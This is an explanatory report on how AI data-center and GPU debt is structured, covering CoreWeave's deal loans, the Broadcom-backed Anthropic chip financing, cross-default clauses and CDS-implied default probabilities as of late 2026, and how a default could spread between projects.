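A building lender can take the land, the building and its power equipment and collect the rent, but it usually can't take chips that belong to the tenant. If the developer on the illustrative campus defaulted, the banks could become the neocloud's landlord, but they couldn't sell its servers. The chip fund's collateral is the servers, which need the banks' building to run. Lenders often sign an access agreement in advance that gives the chip lender time to run, sell or remove the equipment.

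Once a building is full and the rent is coming in, the developer can replace its bank loan with a securitization. In a typical asset-backed deal, a group of SPVs owns one or more data centers and sells bonds that the rents repay. In a commercial mortgage-backed deal, a bank makes a mortgage loan and sells it to a trust, which sells bonds. The developer's SPV still owns the building but now owes the mortgage to the trust. Chip leases can also be securitized, but the bonds need shorter terms because chips lose value much faster than buildings.

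The bonds usually come in layers. Suppose the developer replaces its bank debt with $1.4 billion of senior bonds, $400 million of middle bonds and $200 million of junior bonds, and the campus later sells for $1.5 billion. The senior holders get all their money back, the middle holders get $100 million, and the junior holders get nothing. Junior investors accept that risk for a higher interest rate.

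Triggers in the bond documents divert cash from the developer before a sale is necessary. Suppose the campus earns $208 million a year after costs, 8 percent of the developer's $2.6 billion investment, and the bonds cost $130 million a year in interest, so earnings are 1.6 times interest. The documents might impose a cash trap, which holds surplus cash in a reserve account, when that ratio falls below 1.35, and require early repayment of the bonds when it falls below 1.20. A 20 percent cut in the neocloud's rent would lower the ratio to 1.28 and trigger the cash trap. A 30 percent cut would lower it to 1.12, and the surplus would go toward repaying the bonds, usually starting with the senior layer. In both cases the developer would still own the campus but receive no income from it.

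Bondholders rarely enforce a mortgage themselves. In a mortgage-backed deal, a servicer collects the payments and passes a troubled loan to a special servicer, which can extend the loan, sell it or foreclose. The special servicer must act for all the bondholders, but investors in the most junior layer that still has enough value can typically choose the special servicer. They lose that right if falling appraisals wipe out most of their layer. In the example, an investor with a little over $100 million of junior bonds might choose who handles a default on a $2.6 billion campus. Asset-backed data center deals more often give the deciding vote to the senior class. The developer or its affiliate usually keeps managing the site until that class removes it, often with a backup manager in place.

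The bond's name is therefore not enough to identify who could enforce it. To find out, a reader can look for the terms "controlling class" and "control party" in the indenture of an asset-backed deal or the servicing agreement of a mortgage-backed one.

### When the loan exceeds the value of the chips

The resale value of the chips hardly matters to the lender as long as a solvent customer keeps paying. If the customer leaves, that value determines whether the lender can exit the loan by selling the chips or has to keep the cluster and find someone to run it.

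The table tracks the $4.48 billion chip loan on the illustrative campus, with equal yearly repayments and three assumed rates of decline in the equipment's value. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| End of year | Loan balance | Value at 25% a year | Value at 35% a year | Value at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.48 | 5.60 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| 1 | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.64 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 3.15 | 2.37 | 1.40 |
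| 3 | 1.79 | 2.36 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

If the equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year, it is always worth more than the loan, and the same is true at any rate below about 31 percent. At 35 percent, the loan exceeds the equipment's value by about $0.32 billion after two years and $0.25 billion after three, but the equipment is worth slightly more than the loan by the end of year four. At 50 percent, the shortfall is $0.78 billion after one year and peaks at $1.29 billion after two.

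If the equipment's value falls 35 percent a year, it always covers a loan for 60 percent of the cost, but after two years it falls $0.66 billion short of covering a loan for 90 percent. A lender that finances 90 percent, as DDTL 4.0's lenders do, is relying mostly on the customer to pay. The 24-month gap in DDTL 5.5 has a similar effect. If the illustrative customer left after three years, the neocloud would still owe $1.79 billion, and at the same rate of decline the equipment would not sell for enough to repay it.

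These figures make the lender's position look better than it is in some ways. The $5.6 billion includes networking and other equipment that could be hard to resell, and the lender also has to pay for power, staff and storage until it finds a buyer. If several AI labs failed together, large numbers of used chips could reach the market at once and push prices down, according to Chicago Booth.

There is little public evidence on what large numbers of used chips would sell for, so rental prices are the best available guide to their value. In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions put the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a GPU that first shipped in 2022, at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, a chip rented continuously would bring in about $24,000 a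 year.

Buyers reportedly paid around $30,000 for an H100 in 2023. After three years, it would be worth $3,750 at a 50 percent annual decline, about $8,200 at 35 percent, and about $12,700 at 25 percent. The lowest value seems too low for a chip that can still bring in $24,000 a year in rent. Even if power, hosting, staff and idle time took half the rent, the owner would earn $12,000 from one more year of rental, almost as much as the highest of these values. At current rents, the H100 has probably lost less than 25 percent of its value per year.

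But October's rents reflect strong demand. The lender needs the chips to hold their value after a default, and a large neocloud is more likely to default when demand is weak. Newer chips could also push the older ones' rents down. In late November, the B200, the generation after the H100, had an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two measures are not directly comparable, but the H100 clearly rents for much less. If the supply of B200s caught up with demand, their rent would fall, and the H100's would probably fall with it. The B300's implied price dropped 5.7 percent in that week. The evidence makes the 50 percent case look unlikely today, but it gives a lender little reason to rule out 35 percent in a slump.

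### Chip makers' promises

A chip maker can promise to pay if a customer doesn't, which helps it sell more chips. The promise can also give the chip maker a say in what happens to the compute.

The largest example is AI XPV Platform, a vehicle that Apollo and Blackstone arranged in June 2026 to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Milbank (2026), which advised the investors, calls it the largest private financing ever. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the vehicle is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due to go out by summer 2027.

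| Layer | Size | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go to the senior investors first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

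Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed $20 billion on the senior notes and $3 billion on the junior notes. If the racks sold for $14 billion, the senior investors would receive all of it and Broadcom would pay them another $6 billion. The junior investors would get nothing unless the racks sold for more than $20 billion.

Taking over the lease could suit Broadcom better than a forced sale, which would push down the price of its own products and leave it with a large bill. It would have to pay the rent, but it could look for another user for the racks. Broadcom, a chip maker, would then decide who uses more than a gigawatt of compute, while Apollo's financing arm still owned the vehicle. It might have few users to choose from, since TPUs need Google's software and have fewer experienced users than Nvidia's GPUs.

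Epoch AI notes that investors were willing to lend the $4.5 billion junior layer against Anthropic's promise and the chips alone. But that layer was only 13 percent of the total, investors wanted 2.75 percentage points more on it than on the A2 notes, and they agreed to it before AI debt prices fell in the autumn.

The buildings have separate lenders and a separate backer, Google, which supports the rent. Fluidstack is leasing five data center projects for Anthropic's use, and the companies that own the projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. At Lake Mariner, a TeraWulf site in New York with $3.2 billion of this debt, Google can pay the rent that Fluidstack misses and take over the lease, or pay a termination sum that goes toward the debt. Google also received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

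If Anthropic and Fluidstack both stopped paying, Broadcom could therefore end up with the lease on the racks and Google with the lease on the hall that houses them. Neither could restart the cluster there without the other's cooperation. Google would be in a strong bargaining position because it also designs the chips and could use them itself.

In a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold cloud capacity through early 2032. According to Chicago Booth, Nvidia in effect underwrote the residual value of its own hardware. But Nvidia promised to buy computing capacity, not to repay a particular loan, so CoreWeave would have to keep the chips powered and running to get the money.

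Nvidia's $6.3 billion promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity equals a little over a third of the balance on CoreWeave's seven deal loans, but it isn't reserved for them. A lender that took over one subsidiary would need to check whether the promise covers that subsidiary's chips and whether it continues under a new owner. If both are true, Nvidia would buy the subsidiary's unsold capacity and could use it or, if the contract allows, resell it. Like Broadcom's guarantee, the promise is likely to be weakest in a slump in AI demand, when lenders would need it most.

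## Trace how one default reaches other projects

If a default is confined to one CoreWeave subsidiary, that subsidiary's lenders decide who runs its block of chips. But a default that spreads to the parent company could bankrupt it, and every CoreWeave cluster could then change hands.

Financial trouble at one project can spread to others through contracts or business ties. Some loan contracts let a lender demand repayment because the borrower, or a related company, defaulted on a different loan. Lenders can waive that right, but a waiver doesn't replace the revenue lost when a customer shared by several projects leaves. Projects that borrow from the same funds can also be affected, even without such a clause.

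### Clauses that connect debts

Under a cross-default clause, a default on one debt counts as a default on another. Cross-acceleration is narrower, because the second lender can act only after the first has demanded early repayment. Suppose a neocloud fails a financial test on loan A, and loan A's lenders decide not to act. Loan B's lenders could still demand early repayment under a cross-default clause, but under cross-acceleration they would have to wait until loan A's lenders did so.

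These clauses usually exclude debts below a threshold. Grace periods give the borrower time to fix a breach, and a set share of the lenders can usually waive it.

A parent guarantee gives a project's lenders a claim on the parent for whatever the project fails to pay. A change-of-control clause lets lenders demand repayment if someone takes over the borrower, so a rescuer may need the lenders' consent or enough cash to repay them. A rating trigger requires the borrower to post collateral or repay early after a downgrade, when it may already be short of cash.

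The table compares DDTL 5.0, the chip loan CoreWeave signed in May 2026, with unsecured notes the parent sold a month later under CoreWeave's *9.625% Senior Notes due 2032 Indenture* (2026).

| | DDTL 5.0 | Parent's 2032 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interest | 3 business days' grace, or up to 30 days if new equity covers it | 30 days' grace |
| Missed principal | Immediate default, unless new equity covers it within 30 days | Immediate default |
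| Other broken promises | Up to 30 days to fix, depending on the promise | Usually 60 days after written notice |
| Whose other debts count | The borrower, its subsidiaries and its holding company | The parent, its significant subsidiaries, and debts they guarantee |
| Who can demand repayment | The required lenders, through their agent | The trustee, or holders of 30 percent |

Under the notes' cross-acceleration clause, a missed monthly payment on a deal loan does not affect the notes until that loan's lenders demand the remaining balance or the borrower fails to repay the principal at final maturity. The debt involved must also reach the greater of $200 million or 5 percent of the past year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). The smallest of CoreWeave's seven deal loans stood at $1.14 billion at the end of September, so all seven would meet this threshold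 unless EBITDA exceeded about $23 billion.

CoreWeave's summary of DDTL 5.0 lists "cross-defaults with certain other indebtedness", but the agreement's wording is closer to cross-acceleration. A default on the other debt must cause that debt to fall due early, "with the giving of notice if required". Lawyers could argue over whether that phrase covers a default before the other lender has sent notice.

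Neither document lists a downgrade as a default, but both have change-of-control terms. A takeover is a default under DDTL 5.0 and can require the parent to offer to buy back its notes.

### One missed payment at CoreWeave

If the DDTL 5.0 subsidiary runs short of cash and misses its payment on February 1, 2027, the loan agreement gives its parent, CoreWeave, until March 3 to put in enough equity to cover the gap. Until then, the lenders can't use the shortfall as grounds to demand early repayment or seize collateral. If CoreWeave has the money, the default doesn't spread to its other projects, but the company has less left to support them.

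If no equity arrives, the required lenders can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, roughly $2.7 billion. Because this would happen within a year of signing, the subsidiary would also owe a make-whole payment to compensate lenders for lost interest. The lenders could enforce their liens and also seek repayment from the parent, which has guaranteed the loan.

In CoreWeave's *Second Amendment to Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), the parent backs DDTL 2.0 with an "absolute and unconditional guarantee of payment". A guarantee of payment normally lets lenders claim against the parent without selling the chips first.

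Once the lenders have called DDTL 5.0, the trustee or holders of 30 percent of the 2032 notes can notify CoreWeave of the default and then demand repayment of the notes. That demand lapses automatically if, within 30 days, CoreWeave repays the loan, cures the default or gets a waiver from the loan's lenders. Even if every creditor acted immediately, about two months would pass between the missed payment and the end of those 30 days.

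Each of the parent's other notes, including its convertible and euro notes, has its own indenture and needs the same check. So does the bank credit line, on which the parent owed $1.2 billion at the end of September. Bank credit lines often have broader cross-default clauses than bonds.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that the parent guarantees every deal loan except DDTL 4.0 and the share of DDTL 3.0 owed by one of its two borrowers. The fully guaranteed loans totaled about $10.7 billion at the end of September. Adding the unsecured notes, credit line and vendor financing brings the total the parent owes or guarantees to nearly $40 billion. The parent would have to pay on a guarantee only if that deal's own cash and collateral fell short.

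### From the parent to the other subsidiaries

A default that reaches the parent does not automatically pass down to the other deal subsidiaries. DDTL 5.0's cross-default clause does not cover the parent's debts, and its bankruptcy clause does not cover a filing by the parent. If the other deal loans have similar terms, a subsidiary with a paying customer could stay current on its loan while its parent is in bankruptcy.

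One exception is that a "Guarantor Trigger Event" is also a default under DDTL 5.0. The separate guarantee agreement defines that term, so you need that agreement to tell whether a subsidiary is insulated from its parent. Even if such an event occurred, CoreWeave might argue that the lenders couldn't call the loan, because the loan agreement ties their main remedies to defaults "caused by any Credit Party", a term that seems to exclude the parent.

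A default on DDTL 4.0 could reach CoreWeave, the borrower's parent, even though the lenders have almost no recourse to it. The default terms of CoreWeave's 2032 notes also cover loans that a significant subsidiary owes without any guarantee. DDTL 4.0 is the largest deal loan, at about $4.6 billion, so its borrower may well be significant. If its lenders demanded early repayment, the noteholders could then demand repayment from CoreWeave. That might not be possible if CoreWeave has designated the borrower as an unrestricted subsidiary, which usually exempts a company from most of a bond's terms.

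Defaults can also spread between the loans for the building and the loans for the chips. Under DDTL 5.0, a completely terminated data center lease is a default, even if the customer is still paying. CoreWeave gets up to 90 days to replace a lease that is only suspended. On the illustrative campus, if the developer defaulted and its banks ended the neocloud's lease, the chip loan could go into default too. Many leases include a promise from the building's lender not to evict a paying tenant, which is meant to prevent this.

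### Cash that stops reaching the parent

A parent company can run out of money even if none of its subsidiaries misses a payment. According to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, a blog post about CoreWeave's debt, the DDTL 4.0 loan has a cash trap that stops the subsidiary from sending surplus cash to the parent once a breach of the customer contract is serious enough to allow termination. This can happen even if the customer stays and the loan remains current.

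Suppose a neocloud has five deal subsidiaries that each send the parent company $100 million a year, and the parent owes $350 million a year in interest on its unsecured bonds. If one subsidiary's cash is trapped, the parent still receives $400 million and can pay. If two are trapped, it receives $300 million and can't cover the interest, even though all five deal loans are being paid on time.

A default would also hurt projects under construction. Cape Fear Advisors notes that CoreWeave's newest deal loan covers at most 70 percent of equipment spending, so the parent has to fund the rest. A parent that is short of cash may leave clusters half-equipped. Customers that have paid in advance could lose both the money and the capacity. On November 10, CoreWeave said it expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months.

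### Shared customers

A separate SPV protects a project from its sponsor's bankruptcy, but not from the failure of its tenant. Suppose two campuses each have a 5 percent chance of losing their tenant in a given year. If the tenants are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25 percent. If both campuses rent to the same company and it would leave both together, the chance is 5 percent, or 20 times as high.

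Meta's ventures at Hyperion and El Paso have different majority owners and separate debt vehicles, but Schmedders reports that S&P gave both vehicles a negative outlook when it lowered its outlook on Meta. A negative outlook means a rating may be lowered, so this was neither a default nor a downgrade. But investors who bought both bonds to spread their risk were exposed to Meta's credit through each of them.

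CoreWeave's deal loans depend on different customers, which should help contain a default. Meta's contracts support DDTL 4.0. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) identifies OpenAI as the customer behind DDTL 3.0. CoreWeave describes the customers behind DDTL 5.0 only as two large companies without investment-grade ratings. If OpenAI were one of them, its failure would hit both loans, even though no clause connects the loans. CoreWeave also relied on Microsoft for about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025.

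A test in DDTL 3.0 could pass a problem with OpenAI's contract on to the parent. Over any three months, the amount CoreWeave bills or receives must be at least 85 percent of the amount projected. If the projection is $300 million but delays limit billing to $240 million, or 80 percent, the parent would need to add $15 million of equity to meet the test. If CoreWeave bills a customer in full and the customer pays late, the test might not fail at first, because billed amounts count.

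Oracle is in a similar position between OpenAI and data center owners. It agreed to lease the Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico as part of Stargate, the buildout that OpenAI and SoftBank lead. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reports that this commitment helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from around 20 banks in 2025. The banks are relying on Oracle's rent, which Oracle presumably expects to cover with payments for Stargate capacity. If OpenAI needed less capacity than planned, Oracle would still owe the rent and have to find another user. Peck describes Oracle as the weakest hyperscaler, with the lowest credit rating.

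After delays at Project Jupiter, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, reserving its right to delay payments because of events outside its control. In September 2026, investors reacted by demanding higher yields on notes for AI infrastructure in which Oracle would be a tenant, but part of the increase reversed by the end of the day. Oracle had not cancelled the lease, and it said the project was on schedule. The episode shows that investors treat Oracle's projects as connected, but the quick partial recovery suggests they did not expect Oracle to abandon them.

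### Shared lenders

Seven banks appear on the lists for DDTL 3.0, DDTL 5.0 and the parent's credit line: Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo, Crédit Agricole and Sumitomo Mitsui. CoreWeave named the DDTL 3.0 group when that loan closed, and most of the same banks when it expanded the credit line (CoreWeave, 2025). Banks often sell parts of the loans they arrange, so these lists don't show how much each still holds.

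A lender that takes a loss on one project can spread the trouble by refusing to refinance others. This matters for CoreWeave because the principal it owes in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11 billion during the third quarter of 2026. Bond investors can pull back as well. Schmedders reports that Pimco's funds, which had cut their Hyperion position by about half, also sold about half of a $10 billion investment in debt for an Oracle data center. Pimco sold at a profit before prices fell, so this is not a sign of forced selling. Still, a project that needed new money would find fewer buyers for its debt if other large funds also sold.

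But shared lenders also have a reason to contain a default. A bank that calls a subsidiary's loan could push the parent into bankruptcy and lose money on its credit line to the parent, so it may prefer to give the subsidiary more time.

### Guarantors that weaken with the projects

CoreWeave guarantees its subsidiaries' loans but depends on surplus cash from those same subsidiaries, so its guarantees are worth less than those of a guarantor with independent finances. A slump in demand for compute could shrink that cash just as several lenders asked CoreWeave to pay.

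Chip makers have the same problem. If Anthropic defaulted in an AI slump, its chips would sell for less, so Broadcom would owe more on its guarantee. Broadcom's income from new AI chips would probably be falling at the same time. Google also makes and uses AI chips, but its promises at the TeraWulf sites are probably stronger because it has advertising income to draw on.

The reliability of a guarantee depends on how much the guarantor has promised in total and how much of that could come due at the same time. A company that could easily cover the shortfall on one campus may struggle to cover five. If it fails to pay, lenders who expected payment would have to take over the clusters or sell them when buyers were scarce.

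### Where the chain stops

The clearest barrier to a default spreading is a subsidiary with its own paying customer and bank accounts. Its payment waterfall, which sets the order in which cash is paid out, keeps the parent's bondholders from taking the customer's payments to cover losses on another deal. After a default elsewhere, the subsidiary's cluster could keep serving the same customer as long as someone kept operating it.

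Landlords try to use the same barrier. Applied Digital, a data center developer, leases two North Dakota buildings totaling 250 megawatts to CoreWeave. In March 2026, Applied Digital signed agreements intended to improve the tenants' credit. It noted that CoreWeave was refinancing debt tied to those buildings, and that the new debt was rated A3, compared with BB for the parent.

Lenders can also stop the chain by waiting. By the end of 2025, all of DDTL 3.0's lenders had agreed to an amendment that let CoreWeave use new equity to cure shortfalls without limit until October 28, 2026, and after that in no more than three of any four consecutive months. They also scheduled the first test of debt coverage for October 2027. They required that no default exist when the amendment took effect, so they were accommodating a borrower that was still meeting its terms. A subsidiary in default might get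 a harsher deal.

Waiting is easier when a few people can make the decision. More than 30 funds and insurers signed the amendment to the DDTL 2.0 guarantee, almost all of them through Blackstone affiliates. One firm could therefore negotiate for most of them, but a change of mind at that firm could also end the waiting.

The parent's notes may have many more owners, and holders of 30 percent can demand repayment. If another debt's default set off the demand, a majority can withdraw it once that default is cured or waived. To make it harder for investors to profit from forcing a default, CoreWeave requires noteholders who give notice of one to state that they are not "net short", meaning that they would not gain overall if its debt lost value. If CoreWeave has good reason to doubt that statement, it can go to court, and the process pauses if the other holders giving notice own less than 30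 percent of the notes. This protection does not apply to a default caused by bankruptcy, when the notes fall due automatically.

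## Judge how close default is

No large neocloud appears to have defaulted by early December 2026. CoreWeave was still borrowing that week, when it set terms on a six-year loan to buy Nvidia equipment (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*, 2026). But less than two weeks earlier, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt had reached a record. The loan was cheap because it went to a different part of the company from the one whose debt investors were paying heavily to insure.

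Cross-default clauses matter only after a first default, so the next step is to estimate how likely one is, when it might happen and which borrower would default. Market prices show how worried investors are. Repayment dates show when a borrower has to find cash, and a company whose bond prices have collapsed may still have years to recover if little of its debt is due soon. Stress tests show how far income could drop before a borrower misses payments.

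### How prices moved in autumn 2026

The first sign of trouble came at Project Jupiter, Oracle's New Mexico campus, which was still being built. On September 18, banks including Santander and Jefferies privately quoted the project's roughly $18 billion of loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, a Chinese news brief. Healthy loans trade close to 100. The state land commissioner had rejected part of the project's plans over the summer, Peck reports, and Oracle's force majeure notice became public six days after the quotes. Lenders were at least as worried about late delivery as about Oracle's ability to pay.

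Oracle's own bonds due in 2055 fell to 77 cents on the dollar, which looks worse than it is because very long bonds lose a lot of value when their yields rise a little. A 29-year bond paying 6 percent interest yields about 8 percent at that price, which is expensive for a hyperscaler but well short of distress.

Smaller borrowers were also finding it harder to raise money. In September CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Companies around the world sold $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. Some borrowers may have chosen to wait, so the drop doesn't prove that lenders had pulled out.

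Investors sold AI-related securities around the world on October 7. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, shelved its stock market listing within three days of starting to market it, and shares in Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell more than 32 percent on their first day of trading. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 percent. By October 16 they yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Traders usually call a bond distressed when it yields at least 10 percentage points more than US Treasuries, and CoreWeave's bonds were around that threshold.

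The prices of the loans to CoreWeave's subsidiaries barely moved. *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) gives prices for both kinds of debt in the week of October 20.

| Debt | Who owes it | Price, cents on the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 9.75% notes due 2031 | Parent, unsecured | 79.25 at the low |
| 9.625% notes due 2032 | Parent, unsecured | 77.5 at the low |
| DDTL 5.5 | Deal subsidiary | 97.75 to 98.75 |
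| DDTL 5.0 | Deal subsidiary | 99 to 99.5 |
| DDTL 4.0 | Deal subsidiary | 98.5 to 99.5 |

This gap is probably the most useful evidence market prices offer about control. Investors who pay 99 cents on the dollar for a subsidiary's loan seem to expect that, even if the parent went bankrupt, customers would keep paying or the chips and contracts would cover the debt.

In late October, news came out that Pimco had halved its Meta and Oracle positions. 杨, in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收*, relays a Bloomberg report that the firm sold about $3 billion of the Hyperion debt within eight months of buying it. Bonds for Oracle's Michigan campus later fell from 98.7 cents on the dollar at issue to about 88. Since Pimco sold early, its sales are weak evidence of how near a default was in October. The deals it declined are better evidence. It stayed out of the New Mexico loans, the Broadcom-backed debt for Anthropic's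 chips and about $11 billion of SoftBank junk bonds. It did take $4 billion of a SpaceX financing, so it was still willing to lend to some AI borrowers.

*A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in early November an unnamed seller offered a dozen data center loans at once, totaling about $500 million. One slice was tied to a Stargate site where Oracle had sent a force majeure notice.

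CoreWeave's loan for its Meta contract was the last big test of the year. Banks began marketing it at a yield of at least 7.6 percent, while CoreWeave's 2032 notes yielded about 16 percent (金融界, *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款*, 2026). Investors then placed more than $10 billion in orders for the $4.35 billion loan, which let the banks cut the interest margin from 3.25 to 3 percentage points over the benchmark (金融界, *认购订单超100亿美元*, 2026). At the final price of 98.75 cents on the dollar, the yield is roughly 7.4 percent.

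That is less than half the cost of the parent's debt, but the margin was three quarters of a point wider than CoreWeave paid in March on the floating-rate portion of DDTL 4.0, which was also backed by Meta contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan*, adds that in CoreWeave's filed contracts the customer owes money only if CoreWeave delivers, so these lenders are relying on CoreWeave as well as Meta.

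### From a swap price to a probability

A credit default swap is insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and if the borrower defaults, the seller pays the difference between the debt's face value and what it is then worth. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In mid-October, when CoreWeave's five-year swaps first passed 1,000 basis points, an S&P analyst said that level is generally a sign of distress (Owen 2026, *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*). On November 25 the swaps reached a record 1,314 (Prior 2026, *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*).

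At 1,314 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $1.314 million a year. If creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, a common assumption for unsecured bonds, the seller loses $6 million in a default. The premium matches the expected loss when the yearly default rate is 1.314 divided by 6, or about 21.9 percent. In general, with *s* for the premium, *R* for the share recovered, *h* for the yearly default rate and *t* for the number of years:

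*h* = *s* / (1 − *R*)

Probability of default within *t* years = 1 − e^(−*ht*)

For CoreWeave, *h* is 0.1314 / 0.6 = 0.219. Over five years that gives 1 − e^(−1.095), or about 66 percent. Prior's figure is 68 percent. Trading models also account for the timing of payments and for interest rates, which probably explains the difference.

The result depends heavily on the recovery rate.

| Swap price | 40% recovery | 20% recovery | No recovery |
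|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 basis points | 57% | 46% | 39% |
| 1,200 basis points | 63% | 53% | 45% |
| 1,314 basis points | 66% | 56% | 48% |

A worse recovery implies a lower chance of default because each default costs the seller more, so fewer defaults justify the same premium. CoreWeave's noteholders get only what the subsidiaries' lenders leave, so a recovery of 20 percent is quite possible, and the 56 percent figure deserves as much attention as the 66 percent one.

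Even 56 percent is probably too high as a forecast. Swap sellers charge more than the average loss because a CoreWeave default would most likely come in an AI slump, when their other investments were also losing money. Demand for insurance also pushes the price up. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that investors were buying up swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle. A fund that can't easily sell its loans may buy swaps instead, whatever it thinks of CoreWeave's prospects. Nobody can observe how much of the premium comes from these effects, but if it were half, the five-year probability at 40 percent recovery would fall from 66 to about 42 percent.

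The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which gives about a 20 percent chance of default in the first 12 months. In practice, the risk is concentrated around the dates when debt comes due. Because these swaps insure the parent's debt, none of the percentages is the chance that a particular cluster changes hands.

### The money due in 2027

The principal CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 rose from $6.18 billion to $10.97 billion during the third quarter of 2026. Its interest expense that quarter was $846 million. Four quarters of interest at that rate would add $3.4 billion, bringing the total to about $14.4 billion. That is more than the $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue CoreWeave expects for all of 2026, so it can meet its 2027 payments only if revenue grows quickly or new money comes in.

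Customers' payments cover the deal loans first, so the principal on those loans is less dangerous than the rest. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that, at the third quarter's pace, 43 to 62 percent of the 2027 principal, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, is outside the deal loans. The parent has to repay that amount, much of which is probably short loans from equipment makers.

CoreWeave's operating income will not cover its interest. It was $207 million in the third quarter, about a quarter of the interest bill, according to 中财网's *Meta合同支撑CoreWeave 45亿贷款测试AI融资能力* (2026). This comparison somewhat understates CoreWeave's ability to pay, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which uses no cash in the quarter. But depreciation on chips is still a real cost, because CoreWeave has to replace them.

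CoreWeave is responding with the plan it set out in November, which avoids new unsecured debt. Its chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, extended that plan through 2027 but only "at current yields", according to Cape Fear Advisors, so CoreWeave could issue unsecured debt again if prices recover. It expects deal loans to cover 70 to 100 percent of the cost of the equipment they finance, and its other sources of cash include customer prepayments.

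Prepayments help less than they appear to. A customer that pays in advance pays less later, when loan payments are still due, and CoreWeave owes it the capacity in the meantime. Cape Fear Advisors points out that, where the terms are public, lenders subtract the money already received when they value a contract. So a prepayment gives the parent more cash this winter but can weaken the collateral behind a deal loan.

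CoreWeave's obvious fallback is to sell shares, and it has a program to sell up to 35 million. At the $44.15 closing price that Prior reports, the full program would raise about $1.5 billion, a small part of what the parent may owe outside the deal loans. In September it raised $4.2 billion from convertible notes paying 2.875 percent, but that was before its share price halved.

Other companies are further from repayment and closer to a funding gap. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion in capital and has not completed a data center, according to Parekh, and its stock market listing is on hold. Nebius has raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion its plans require, according to its chief executive. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August and plans for nearly 500,000, and Anthropic can exit a $45 billion contract if a West Virginia project is delayed.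 If these companies fail to raise their next round, they will probably leave unfinished sites, and whoever takes over will get land, permits and power connections but few working chips.

### How much bad news the debt can absorb

The simplest stress test measures how far a project's income can fall before it misses a payment. On the illustrative campus, the neocloud borrowed $4.48 billion at 9 percent and repays the principal in equal installments over five years. If the hyperscaler's contract brings in $1.6 billion a year after rent, power and staff, that income can fall by 19 percent in the first year, when loan payments total about $1.30 billion. In the fifth year, payments drop to $0.98 billion and income can fall by 39 percent.

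A loan like this is therefore easiest to push into default when it is new, and most of CoreWeave's largest deal loans date from 2026. But new chips are worth more, so lenders who seized them would recover more of their money.

The most detailed public test of the system as a whole is the one Stefan Hepp describes for Chicago Booth. He assumes that AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value and works out the effect on each type of debt. Loans against shares are affected quickly because lenders can demand more collateral. Project loans suffer when a tenant weakens, a borrower fails a financial test or a loan needs refinancing. Strong companies mostly just pay more to borrow. He estimates $60 billion to $140 billion of realized credit losses.

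Hepp calls the share-price fall an illustrative calibration and gives no probability for it. His totals leave out signed leases that have not started, which S&P put at about $675 billion. He also says that nobody can reliably measure support from vendors such as Broadcom. The debt he counts comes to about $1.07 trillion, so the losses would be 6 to 13 percent of it. If hyperscaler bonds took no losses, holders of the remaining debt would take severe losses of 11 to 26 percent.

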